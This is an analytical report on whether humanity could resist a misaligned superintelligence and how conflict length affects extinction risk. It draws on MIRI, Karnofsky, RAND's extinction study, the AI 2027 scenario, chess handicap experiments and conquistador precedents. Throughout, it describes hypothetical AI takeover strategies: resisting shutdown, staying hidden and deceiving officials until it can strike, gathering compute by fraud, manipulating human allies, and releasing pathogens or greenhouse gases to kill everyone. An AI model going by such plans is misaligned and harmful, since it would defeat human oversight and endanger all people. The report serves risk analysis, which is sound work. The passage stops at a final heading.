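# Could humanity hold out against a superintelligence, and would a longer contest make extinction more likely?

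## What is being asked, and who disagrees

Some researchers who study AI risk think a future AI system far more capable than any person could turn against the people who built it. No AI has ever fought humanity, and writers on the subject disagree about whether one ever will. Still, many arguments about AI policy depend on assumptions about how such a fight would go. This report mainly asks how much resistance people could offer, for how long, and whether a longer fight would make human extinction more or less likely overall.

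It is not obvious whether a longer contest would make extinction more likely. Each extra month of fighting is another month in which something could kill everybody, but people might also use that time to find a way to win.

### The terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and research. Stockfish, the leading chess program, beats every human player but does not qualify because it can only play chess. *The Problem*, a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence slightly more strictly, as a system that surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones.

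An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. It need not be malicious. In MIRI's example, an AI has the goal of moving a ball up a hill, and people who get in the way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. Being switched off would also stop the AI from moving the ball, so MIRI argues that a capable system would resist shutdown even if nobody had given it an instinct for self-preservation.

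*Takeover* means that an AI gains control over the world's decisive resources against human wishes, whether or not people die. *Disempowerment* means that people survive but permanently lose control over their future. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. Popular discussion tends to conflate the three, but the academic literature often distinguishes them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), for instance, lists humanity's loss of control over its future, the disenfranchisement of all humans and extinction as separate ways a takeover could be a catastrophe.

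*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that an AI that had taken over might leave some people alive. Even if it expanded its industry until the oceans boiled, it could keep people alive in a shelter. This would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. The survivors would have no power. Given a takeover, the notes put the chance of extinction at about 25 percent and the expected share of people killed at about half. These are guesses, and the notes call the topic "very speculative". One commenter shared many of the intuitions but gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would care even a little.

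Disempowerment can also happen without an attack. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites work by Kulveit and colleagues on how humans could lose control of a civilisation through many small changes, until they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". For example, companies and ministries might hand over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes such a loss as a process in which consequential authority moves to AI, human agency erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Nobody could say when the defeat happened, and a theory of battles would explain little about it.

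Extinction is a much more extreme outcome than the collapse of civilisation. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. So an argument that an AI could wreck the world is only part of an argument that it could end humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the full argument must also explain why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail, in populations that live far apart and in very different circumstances.

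### Two lengths of time

"How long would we have?" can refer to two periods. The *development period* comes before any conflict, while AI grows more capable and people can prepare. The *contest* is the open conflict, from the first hostile act to extinction, human victory, a settlement or surrender.

Claims about the length of the development period do not carry over to the length of a conflict. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that superintelligence is less risky if it comes in ten years than in three, and less risky still if it comes in thirty. His claim is about the development period. MIRI also wants a long delay, possibly long enough for several generations of researchers to work on the problem, but expects people to lose decisively once a misaligned superintelligence exists. Someone can consistently want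 decades of preparation and think that a decade of war would be a disaster, or that a war could never last that long.

The two periods are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. The LessWrong review *If anyone builds it everyone dies another semi outsider* retells the illustrative story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the story, an AI spends a few years gathering computing power by fraud and theft and building biological laboratories. Then it releases a slow, worldwide pathogen that only it can treat, and only partially. Human institutions give it more and more computing power in the hope of a treatment. On the definitions above, the covert years belong to the development period and the contest begins with the release of the pathogen, even though the people in the story don't know that they are in one. A contest's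 length may therefore include time when nobody resists because nobody has noticed it.

Humanity could surrender long before it goes extinct, if it goes extinct at all. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to Vermeer and his colleagues in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, remarks that an AI with secure control would be in no hurry and could have billions of years to carry out its plans. Redwood Research counts extinction as the result of a takeover if it follows within 300 years. Humanity could thus lose a contest in one week and die out generations later. Anyone who asks whether short contests are deadlier than long ones has to include those later deaths, or every quick surrender will look safe.

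### Resisting and surviving

"Holding out" is also ambiguous. It can mean being able to stop or hurt the AI (*resisting*) or only staying alive (*surviving*).

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the first in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. If most of the servers that run the AI are in a few places, people who recognise the danger could drastically cut the number of running copies by attacking or shutting down those places. People in that position have *leverage*, meaning they can destroy some of the AI's assets or withhold something it needs.

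*AI 2027* is an example of the second. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published this scenario in April 2025, and Buterin quotes it at length. In its darker ending, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. Most people die within hours. Some preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines survive the attack, but drones then hunt them down. The sailors hold out longer than anyone in the cities, but nothing they do slows the AI.

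Conversely, a government might be able to cut the power to every large data centre in its territory and still have no means of protecting its citizens from a disease. An estimate that humanity would "last five years" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies whether people would spend those years fighting or hiding. Hiding prolongs the contest but doesn't necessarily improve humanity's chance of winning it.

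### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

Asking whether a longer contest means more risk requires two quantities. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The *cumulative risk* is the chance that it has happened by a given date.

Suppose that the hazard of extinction is a constant 10 percent a year. It is tempting to add up ten such years and arrive at certainty. But the hazard in the sixth year applies only to the cases in which humanity is still there after the fifth, and those become fewer as time passes. For a constant hazard *h* that acts continuously over a time *t*, the formula is

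cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−*ht*)

With *h* = 0.1 per year and *t* = 10 years, *ht* equals 1, and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. After five years it is 39 percent and after twenty it is 86 percent. (Someone who applies a flat 10 percent chance once at the end of each year gets 65 percent over ten years. The small gap comes from the difference between yearly steps and a continuous process.)

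The 10 percent is made up, and nobody has measured such a rate. The example also assumes a constant hazard, under which an extra year always adds risk. In a real contest the hazard might fall as people dug in or rise as the AI built more factories, and the fight might end because one side won. A short contest can also be more dangerous than a long one with a low yearly rate. A single night with a 70 percent chance of extinction is deadlier than the ten years just described.

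### The main positions

Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose totally, and to lose quickly once open conflict begins, though in their own story years of hidden preparation come first. The sixth chapter of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled *We'd Lose*. MIRI says that a superintelligent adversary "will not offer a fair fight" and would stay undetectable, or make itself indispensable, until it could strike decisively. Its research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90 percent without an aggressive near-term policy response. In a review of the book, Steven Adler gives one reason there might be no second chance: nobody can unplug a misaligned superintelligence once it has copied itself across the internet.

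Karnofsky argues that AIs with only human-level ability could defeat all of humanity by force of numbers. By defeat he means that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so his claim is about takeover, of which extinction is one possible form. He sets aside whether AIs would want to attack.

Buterin thinks the outcome of a contest isn't fixed in advance, because people can prepare in ways that make it harder for a leading AI to eliminate everyone else. He doesn't promise that humans would win, and he thinks an AI war fought with biological weapons would still be extremely dangerous. But a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter the AI from trying.

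The RAND team began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer reports that they became less sure of this, concluding that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but that they could not rule it out. They too asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Karnofsky and the RAND team could both be right about the same war if the AI won and a few million people lived on in captivity. Yudkowsky and Soares are much harder to reconcile with Buterin, who thinks that human defences, helped by other AIs, would improve along with the attacker. They disagree about what would cause what in the future, which seems typical of disputes about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down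 what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Opposing guests differed mostly over forecasts and over what causes what, and rarely over current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the method covers only the reasoning that people voice, so the study is better evidence of what the two sides disagree about than of how many experts take each side.

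### What kind of evidence there is

All of the evidence is indirect and comes from models, written scenarios, exercises, historical analogies and incidents with systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Each can expose a gap in an argument. For example, an analysis of pathogens can show that an attack has to reach isolated communities, but not how well a superintelligence would solve that problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

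Published estimates of the risk vary widely, as one would expect when there are no past cases to count. Vermeer says that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. According to MIRI, Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's team working on controlling superintelligence, said in August 2023 that the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe was probably between 10 and 90 percent. MIRI's own leadership puts it above 90 percent. These figures rest on different conditions and cover different periods, so they are not estimates of the same quantity.

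## How far greater skill makes up for fewer resources

A misaligned superintelligence would begin with no territory, no army and no body. People would own the power stations, the weapons and the buildings that house its computers. Those who expect the AI to win anyway think its skill would outweigh these disadvantages, and they often use chess to explain why.

### The chess argument

An amateur playing the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can safely predict that she will lose, even though she cannot predict his moves. If she could, she would be as good as he is. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, similarly argues that our inability to list the steps by which a superintelligence would beat humanity is no reason to expect it to fail. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a proof by contradiction that such a system would be unpredictable. Anyone who could predict every decision of a system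 smarter than all people could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise.

The proof covers only the moves. Confidence about the result has to come from experience, and in chess nearly all of that comes from games that start with equal armies. AISafety.info adds that the space of possible strategies must also be large and complex enough that surprisingly good ones can go unnoticed. Carlsen, for example, can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child already plays it perfectly.

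The real world easily meets the second condition but not the first, since a superintelligence would start with far fewer resources than its opponents. Chess players have long tested that situation by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without some of their pieces.

### Playing without a queen

The blogger titotal ran such a test in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated *d* points above an opponent expects to score

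1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points, so a lead of 400 is worth about 91 percent. titotal is a casual player with an estimated rating of 1100. Stockfish, at about 3550, should lose to such a player roughly once in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won about 90 percent of the time. Without two bishops Stockfish lost about half its games. Without a rook it lost only one game in about fifty.

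The winning method was simply to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity, because each even exchange makes the extra queen a larger share of the remaining material. titotal concluded that the task becomes too difficult for any intelligence at some level of disadvantage.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* objected that Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will play perfectly. It avoids traps that a perfect player would see, even when an amateur would fall for them. That is a bad way to play from a lost position, so the experiment probably understates what a strong engine can do.

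Developers in the community around another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since built bots specifically for odds games. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by a fellow developer and Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, describes the training. A neural network plays 100,000 to 500,000 games with pieces missing against other networks that imitate human players. It learns which mistakes people tend to make, and the bot then searches for moves that invite them.

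The project reported the results below in *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). International masters are typically rated around 2400, and grandmasters, who hold the highest title, are mostly rated above 2500.

| Leela's handicap | Human's thinking time | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
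| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Tournament players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Two knights | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Mostly juniors | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |
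| Queen, in return for one of the human's knights | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Masters and grandmasters, over 400 games | Only one player, Jeffery Xiong, beat it overall, by 20 to 14 |

An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, gave grandmasters a knight in three matches at the Lenderman time control and won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. An early Leela bot playing without its queen performed at around 1800 on the chess site Lichess. By late 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put Leela's rating at queen odds at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control. The Elo formula predicts that titotal, whose Lichess rating in slower games was 1600, would score about 9 percent against a bot rated 2000. So a queen advantage that gave a 90 percent win rate against Stockfish might help very little against an engine that exploits human mistakes.

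Thinking time matters almost as much as material. When Leela gave up a rook, it performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz (games of a few minutes), which is better than nearly every human. In slow games its rating was 2321, and Kaufman estimates that an international master would break even against it. By his figures, slow play also helps people in ordinary chess by about 500 points, but here the difference was about 600. Leela hardly used the extra time. It played at blitz speed throughout and handled up to twelve games at once on one graphics card.

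Even with all that time, the humans needed near-perfect play to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy score below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Leela kept the position complicated until the losing players overlooked something. The winners found ways to simplify the position.

Leela's skill stops being enough when it has too few pieces. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a beginner who had played about fifteen ordinary games describes beating a version without bishops or knights on about the ninth attempt. Once Leela was down to a couple of pieces, the beginner could check every reply it had. According to the post, the recorded results probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat.

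The value of a handicap also depends on who receives it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points near master level, 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. This seems to me the most useful lesson for a contest with an AI. Humanity's larger stock of weapons and factories would help a lot if people knew how to use them against it, but little if they kept losing them through mistakes.

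### Why chess is an imperfect guide

Chess may understate how well the stronger side would do in the real world, because Leela has to start the game a rook down. An AI with few resources could wait, cooperate, make allies and gather strength in secret, and the LessWrong commenters point out that a sensible human in its place would do exactly that. In titotal's hopeful case, people discover the AI early, while it still depends on human electricity and all the world's armies oppose it. A capable AI would try hard to avoid a conflict under those conditions.

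Chess players also take turns. In a real conflict, a fast AI could act many times before a committee had finished reading its first briefing, and the blitz results suggest how much being short of time hurts a player. An AI might also persuade some of its opponents to change sides, which can't happen in chess.

Chess also gives the engine other advantages. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and Leela can easily rehearse the same contest hundreds of thousands of times. An AI planning a takeover could rehearse against models of human society, but it couldn't check those models against previous takeovers. The Leela results also come from people playing without computer help. A grandmaster with an extra rook and a copy of Stockfish would be much harder to beat, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control might likewise help to defeat a cleverer rogue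 one.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* considers much larger handicaps. In chess, a superintelligence with only a king and pawns would lose to a mediocre player with a full set. The essay claims that in the strategy game StarCraft, a 30-second head start would probably let a great human player beat a superintelligence consistently, and that trying to conquer the world would be like starting with one drone on a map covered with enemy bases. The first example is convincing. The essay offers no StarCraft games to support the second, and the third assumes that the AI would fight alone with only the resources it started with, which is not the case in most takeover stories.

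An AI wouldn't need to be better than people at everything to win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that people understand some chess positions better than Stockfish does, though it still beats them.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes doesn't depend on brilliance at all. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, arriving around 2036, and asks how many copies its developer could run. He adapts his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that such systems might need. Training the AI takes 10^30 computing operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives

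10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and around 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies might have the skills of highly paid scientists and engineers, and they could earn money to rent more hardware, so Karnofsky treats 300 million as a starting point.

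The result depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and switching to the central estimate for that input alone would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give a larger number than his. These are guesses about a machine that did not exist when he made them, so the argument supports only the rough conclusion that there might be very many copies.

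Even 300 million AI copies would be outnumbered more than fifteen to one by people of working age, and they would have no bodies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. To win, the AIs would first have to acquire property and servers that people couldn't shut down, perhaps through human allies, and then equipment.

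I most doubt the assumption that the AIs would all be on the same side. Karnofsky stipulates this when he asks what would happen if AI systems coordinated to overthrow humanity. Some people hope for a balance of power between many AIs, and he replies that such a balance is no help if the AIs coordinate against us. That is true, but it leaves open whether they would coordinate. If half of the copies worked for people, the same arithmetic would give humanity 150 million tireless engineers. On the other hand, copies of one system start with the same goals and training, unlike the soldiers in any human army.

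### The conquistadors

A few times in history, a small force with better weapons and organisation has taken over a much larger society. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, collected three of these cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

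Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and within a few years the Spanish held the Inca capital. Hernán Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops. In the same period, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, including Goa and Malacca, thousands of miles from home.

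The usual reply is that the Europeans had help. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, many of them from Tlaxcala, a city that had its own quarrel with the Aztecs. Smallpox was killing people on all sides of the war. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, had struck the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived, and two brothers had just fought a civil war over the throne.

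Kokotajlo answers that disease can't explain Albuquerque's success, because it gave Europeans no comparable advantage in Asia. But Albuquerque's conquest, the only one of the cases without an epidemic, was also the smallest. He captured trading ports and left the large inland states standing. Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had read more history and his overall opinion hadn't changed.

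I think Cortés's allies help Kokotajlo's argument more than they hurt it. He started with very little and got most of his army from the society he was attacking. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. An AI that could set governments against one another wouldn't need an army of its own at the start.

Three successes are a biased sample, though. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Even Pizarro's victory was incomplete, since an Inca state held out in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572, some forty years after he arrived. The Mapuche, in what is now southern Chile, fought the Spanish from the mid-sixteenth century. They took up horses, changed their tactics, and forced the empire to accept a frontier. They kept their independence until the Chilean army occupied their land in the 1880s.

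A better-equipped invader can take a capital in two years and still fail to subdue a people for three centuries, as Spain failed with the Mapuche. But the Mapuche could capture Spanish horses and learn to ride them. If an AI's advantage were its intelligence, people might have nothing comparable to capture. Spain was also willing to leave the Mapuche alone for long periods, and an AI trying to kill everyone would not be.

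### What skill cannot do

Some tasks are impossible at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system, for example, small uncertainties grow exponentially. An initial error δ becomes roughly δ·e^(λ*t*) after a time *t*, where λ measures how fast errors grow. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that the length of a forecast therefore grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each equal extension requires multiplying the precision again.

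Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After twelve hits, it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a bumper. A superintelligence that measured the ball's position five times more precisely could predict only one more bounce.

However, it is easy to set such a ceiling too low. Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions fed to GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, for forecasts covering 2020. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts stayed useful beyond 30 days. The study shows that better forecasts are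 possible, but nobody has shown how to find such starting conditions in real time, and they helped a different weather model much less, by 21 percent at best.

Similar limits may apply to predicting human behaviour. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) reports that where the brain behaves chaotically, even a perfect copy would stop matching the original within about a second. An AI therefore couldn't reliably plan a manipulation by testing different sentences on a simulation of its victim. It could still use statistics and rules of thumb, as advertisers and fraudsters do, so chaos is a much stronger argument against precise control of a person than against persuasion.

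According to AI Impacts' summary, Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that people with specialised AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligence over the long run. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks the advantage from greater intelligence may well be smaller than people expect, but doubts that it is close to zero. The Swedish figures could also just mean that chief executives need other traits, such as charisma.

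*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that chaos limits human planning too, yet humans have taken over most of the planet. A planner can avoid chaotic systems or control them. A double pendulum, for example, swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration at its base holds it upright. One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that a planner doesn't need to forecast the weather if the plan works in both rain and sunshine. I think the objection is right about takeover in general. Chaos does make the more elaborate stories implausible, such as the one in which an AI wins through a chain of events it sets off by saying a single odd sentence to an engineer.

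The need for physical experiments is a more serious obstacle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads. The essay predicts that drug testing and economic policy will be slow for similar reasons, since societies won't allow reckless experiments on people. A hostile AI wouldn't share those scruples, so part of this limit wouldn't apply to it. But it would still have to wait for cells to grow and for machines to be built, and each experiment outside a computer would risk discovery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that noisy data about chaotic processes yield little insight, however clever the analyst is.

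Hidden information could favour either side. titotal counts secrets among the things that help the more intelligent party, and an AI trained on most of what people have written would know far more about humans than they knew about it. But it might not know where every submarine was, or what two officials had agreed on a walk without their phones. Mistakes about such things would be hard to correct after an attack had begun. An AI would have good reason to prefer existing weapons whose effects people have measured over an invention that had to work the first time.

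## Whether an opening attack could kill everyone

A contest can be long only if the opening attack does not end it. The evidence on whether such an attack could kill everyone consists of a story, a scenario analysis and some admittedly speculative estimates.

### The attack in *AI 2027*

The best-known description of such an attack comes from the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which the United States puts beating China ahead of safety. In September 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of a misaligned system, Agent-4, at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4's goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It gives people's preferences about as much weight as most people give those of insects. Superintelligence follows in December.

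In the passage of AI 2027 that Vitalik Buterin quotes, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It expands around people until they get in its way. In mid-2030, it attacks with biological weapons that infect almost everyone before doing any visible harm, and drones kill the few survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival" (also quoted in Cityview, 2025).

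The order of events matters more than the choice of weapon. Consensus-1 has effectively taken over before it attacks. It has its own factories, robots and drones, and it no longer needs people to maintain its computers. If Agent-4 had tried the same attack in September 2027, it would have had no drone fleet to send after the survivors and nobody to keep its data centres running. So the scene is much weaker evidence about what an AI could do at the start of a contest, while people still controlled most of the world's industry.

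The characters get a warning in July 2027, when an outside evaluator finds that a smaller OpenBrain model can be alarmingly good at helping amateurs design biological weapons. The government sees a significant chance that terrorists with a stolen copy could destroy civilisation. The model resists misuse as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers, and the company releases it to the public.

AI Futures Project, which wrote the story, already doubts one of its premises. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In that world, an AI planning to kill everyone would have to hide its plan from other very capable AIs or persuade them to join.

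### Why an AI might strike only once

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a superintelligence would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The main reason to expect such a sudden attack is that any warning would let people cut the power to data centres, close borders and use their weapons. An attack in stages would give them that warning after the first stage, so MIRI expects a superintelligence to stay hidden until it can win outright.

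*But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a motive for leaving no survivors. It asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind, and mentions that people might otherwise build more AIs. A few million farmers would be no threat to a superintelligence by themselves, but people would already have shown that they can build one, and a second might be a threat.

These are good reasons for an AI to attack by surprise, but weaker reasons to kill everyone at once, because it could remove the danger by destroying people's ability to respond and to build computers. Even in the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's own book, people don't all die at once, because the disease works slowly. An AI that tried to kill everyone in a single attack would also have to succeed without first testing the attack on the real target, and the attempt would reveal its intentions even if some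 people survived.

### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study. They began sceptical that AI could cause human extinction, because humans are adaptable, plentiful and dispersed, and they tried to prove that hypothesis wrong. They worked out what an AI would have to do to kill every person with nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. The collapse of civilisation didn't count. The study used scenario analysis, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls it a wargame.

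The team found no way for nuclear war to cause human extinction. Nine countries own a little over 12,000 warheads, so each warhead would have to kill about 670,000 people to leave no survivors, and most people don't live that close together. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that fallout and nuclear winter would probably not kill the survivors. Even if an AI set off the weapons over the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

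An AI would first have to get nuclear weapons launched, and the study considers three ways this might happen. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI might deceive officials with false messages about an adversary or manipulated technical data. Or it might take control of nuclear systems without permission. Any of these could cause an enormous disaster, but the RAND team saw no plausible way for AI to turn that disaster into extinction.

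RAND could not reach a verdict on pathogens. Vermeer's figure of about 800,000 survivors assumes that one person in 10,000 lives:

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

Each additional nine in the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten. A death rate of 99.999 percent would leave 80,000 people, and 99.9999 percent would leave 8,000, which is still above Vermeer's minimum for reviving the species. To leave less than one survivor on average, an attack would have to kill about 99.99999999 percent of humanity.

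The calculation assumes that the disease reaches everybody. If it reaches a share *a* of the population and kills a share *m* of those people, the number of survivors is

8,000,000,000 × (1 − *a* × *m*)

A disease that kills everyone it infects but misses one person in 10,000 would leave 800,000 people alive. Vermeer's team at RAND thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. Reaching everyone would be harder, because communities would isolate themselves once they recognised that the pandemic could end the species. The AI would then have to infect them or kill them in some other way. The team didn't know whether an AI could do this, and said that it could not rule out extinction.

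According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all the AI experts it asked about their biggest fear named a killer pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. They mainly had in mind someone using AI to make one before governments and companies have good enough defences, which Axios calls plausible but not likely. Axios also reports a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12 percent. A catastrophe is a much lower bar than extinction, so neither the fear nor the survey is much evidence about the isolated communities that RAND was worried about. Buterin thinks that even the attack in *AI 2027* would be far from certain to work if the defenders had advanced AI too.

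The study's most alarming result concerned manufactured greenhouse gases, some of which are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles, but Vermeer says that a mass of these gases smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" that might falsify its hypothesis, though the team found it unclear what AI would contribute.

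An AI trying to cause extinction with greenhouse gases would have to direct chemical manufacturing on a huge scale while hiding the purpose and effects from inspectors. RAND saw the clearest threat of extinction in this scenario, but it would unfold much more slowly than a surprise strike. The gases would accumulate and the planet would warm while people were still alive to notice, so they might have years to react.

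### What the attacker would need

Across the three scenarios, the RAND team identified four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

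Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The list resembles the approach in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which divides a path to extinction into stages, from the first real-world harm to the failure of any recovery. Evidence for one stage doesn't establish the next. If an AI broke into a chemical company's network, for instance, we would learn something about access but very little about whether people in Tasmania would survive any chemicals released from the factory.

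*Extinction of the human species* describes the requirement for extinction as killing virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leaving the remainder unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. This is somewhat easier than killing every person directly. Eight hundred thousand survivors in a few well-supplied regions would be much better able to survive and reproduce than the same number scattered in groups of ten.

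RAND judged each method of attack separately, which may also make extinction look harder to cause than it would be. RAND acknowledges that a capable attacker might well combine methods. For example, a disease might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. RAND adds that extinction could follow even if a viable number of people survived the attack, because a much smaller and poorer population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

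How many more people a combination of attacks would kill depends on whether the same people tend to survive each one. Suppose two attacks would each kill 99 percent of humanity. If surviving one made no difference to the chance of surviving the other, together they would leave 1 percent of 1 percent of people, or 800,000 again. In practice, people who survived one would be more likely to survive the other. The crew of a remote research station, for example, is hard to reach by almost any method, so a second indiscriminate attack would kill less than 99 percent of those who survived the first.

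An AI that could find the survivors and try again would have much better odds. Imagine 1,000 isolated communities, and an AI with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it destroys them all is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

Now suppose that it can return to every community it missed, with the same 99 percent chance of success. Each community then has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving both attempts, and the chance of total destruction becomes

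0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90, or about 90 percent.

These numbers are made up, and people who had already survived one attack would be harder to surprise. Still, the gap between the two results is very large, but a second attempt is only possible if the AI still has working machines. In *AI 2027*, drones make the second attempt. In RAND's pathogen scenario, a second attempt would be difficult because the infrastructure that today's AI depends on would almost certainly shut down after enough people had died.

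### What a failed search can prove

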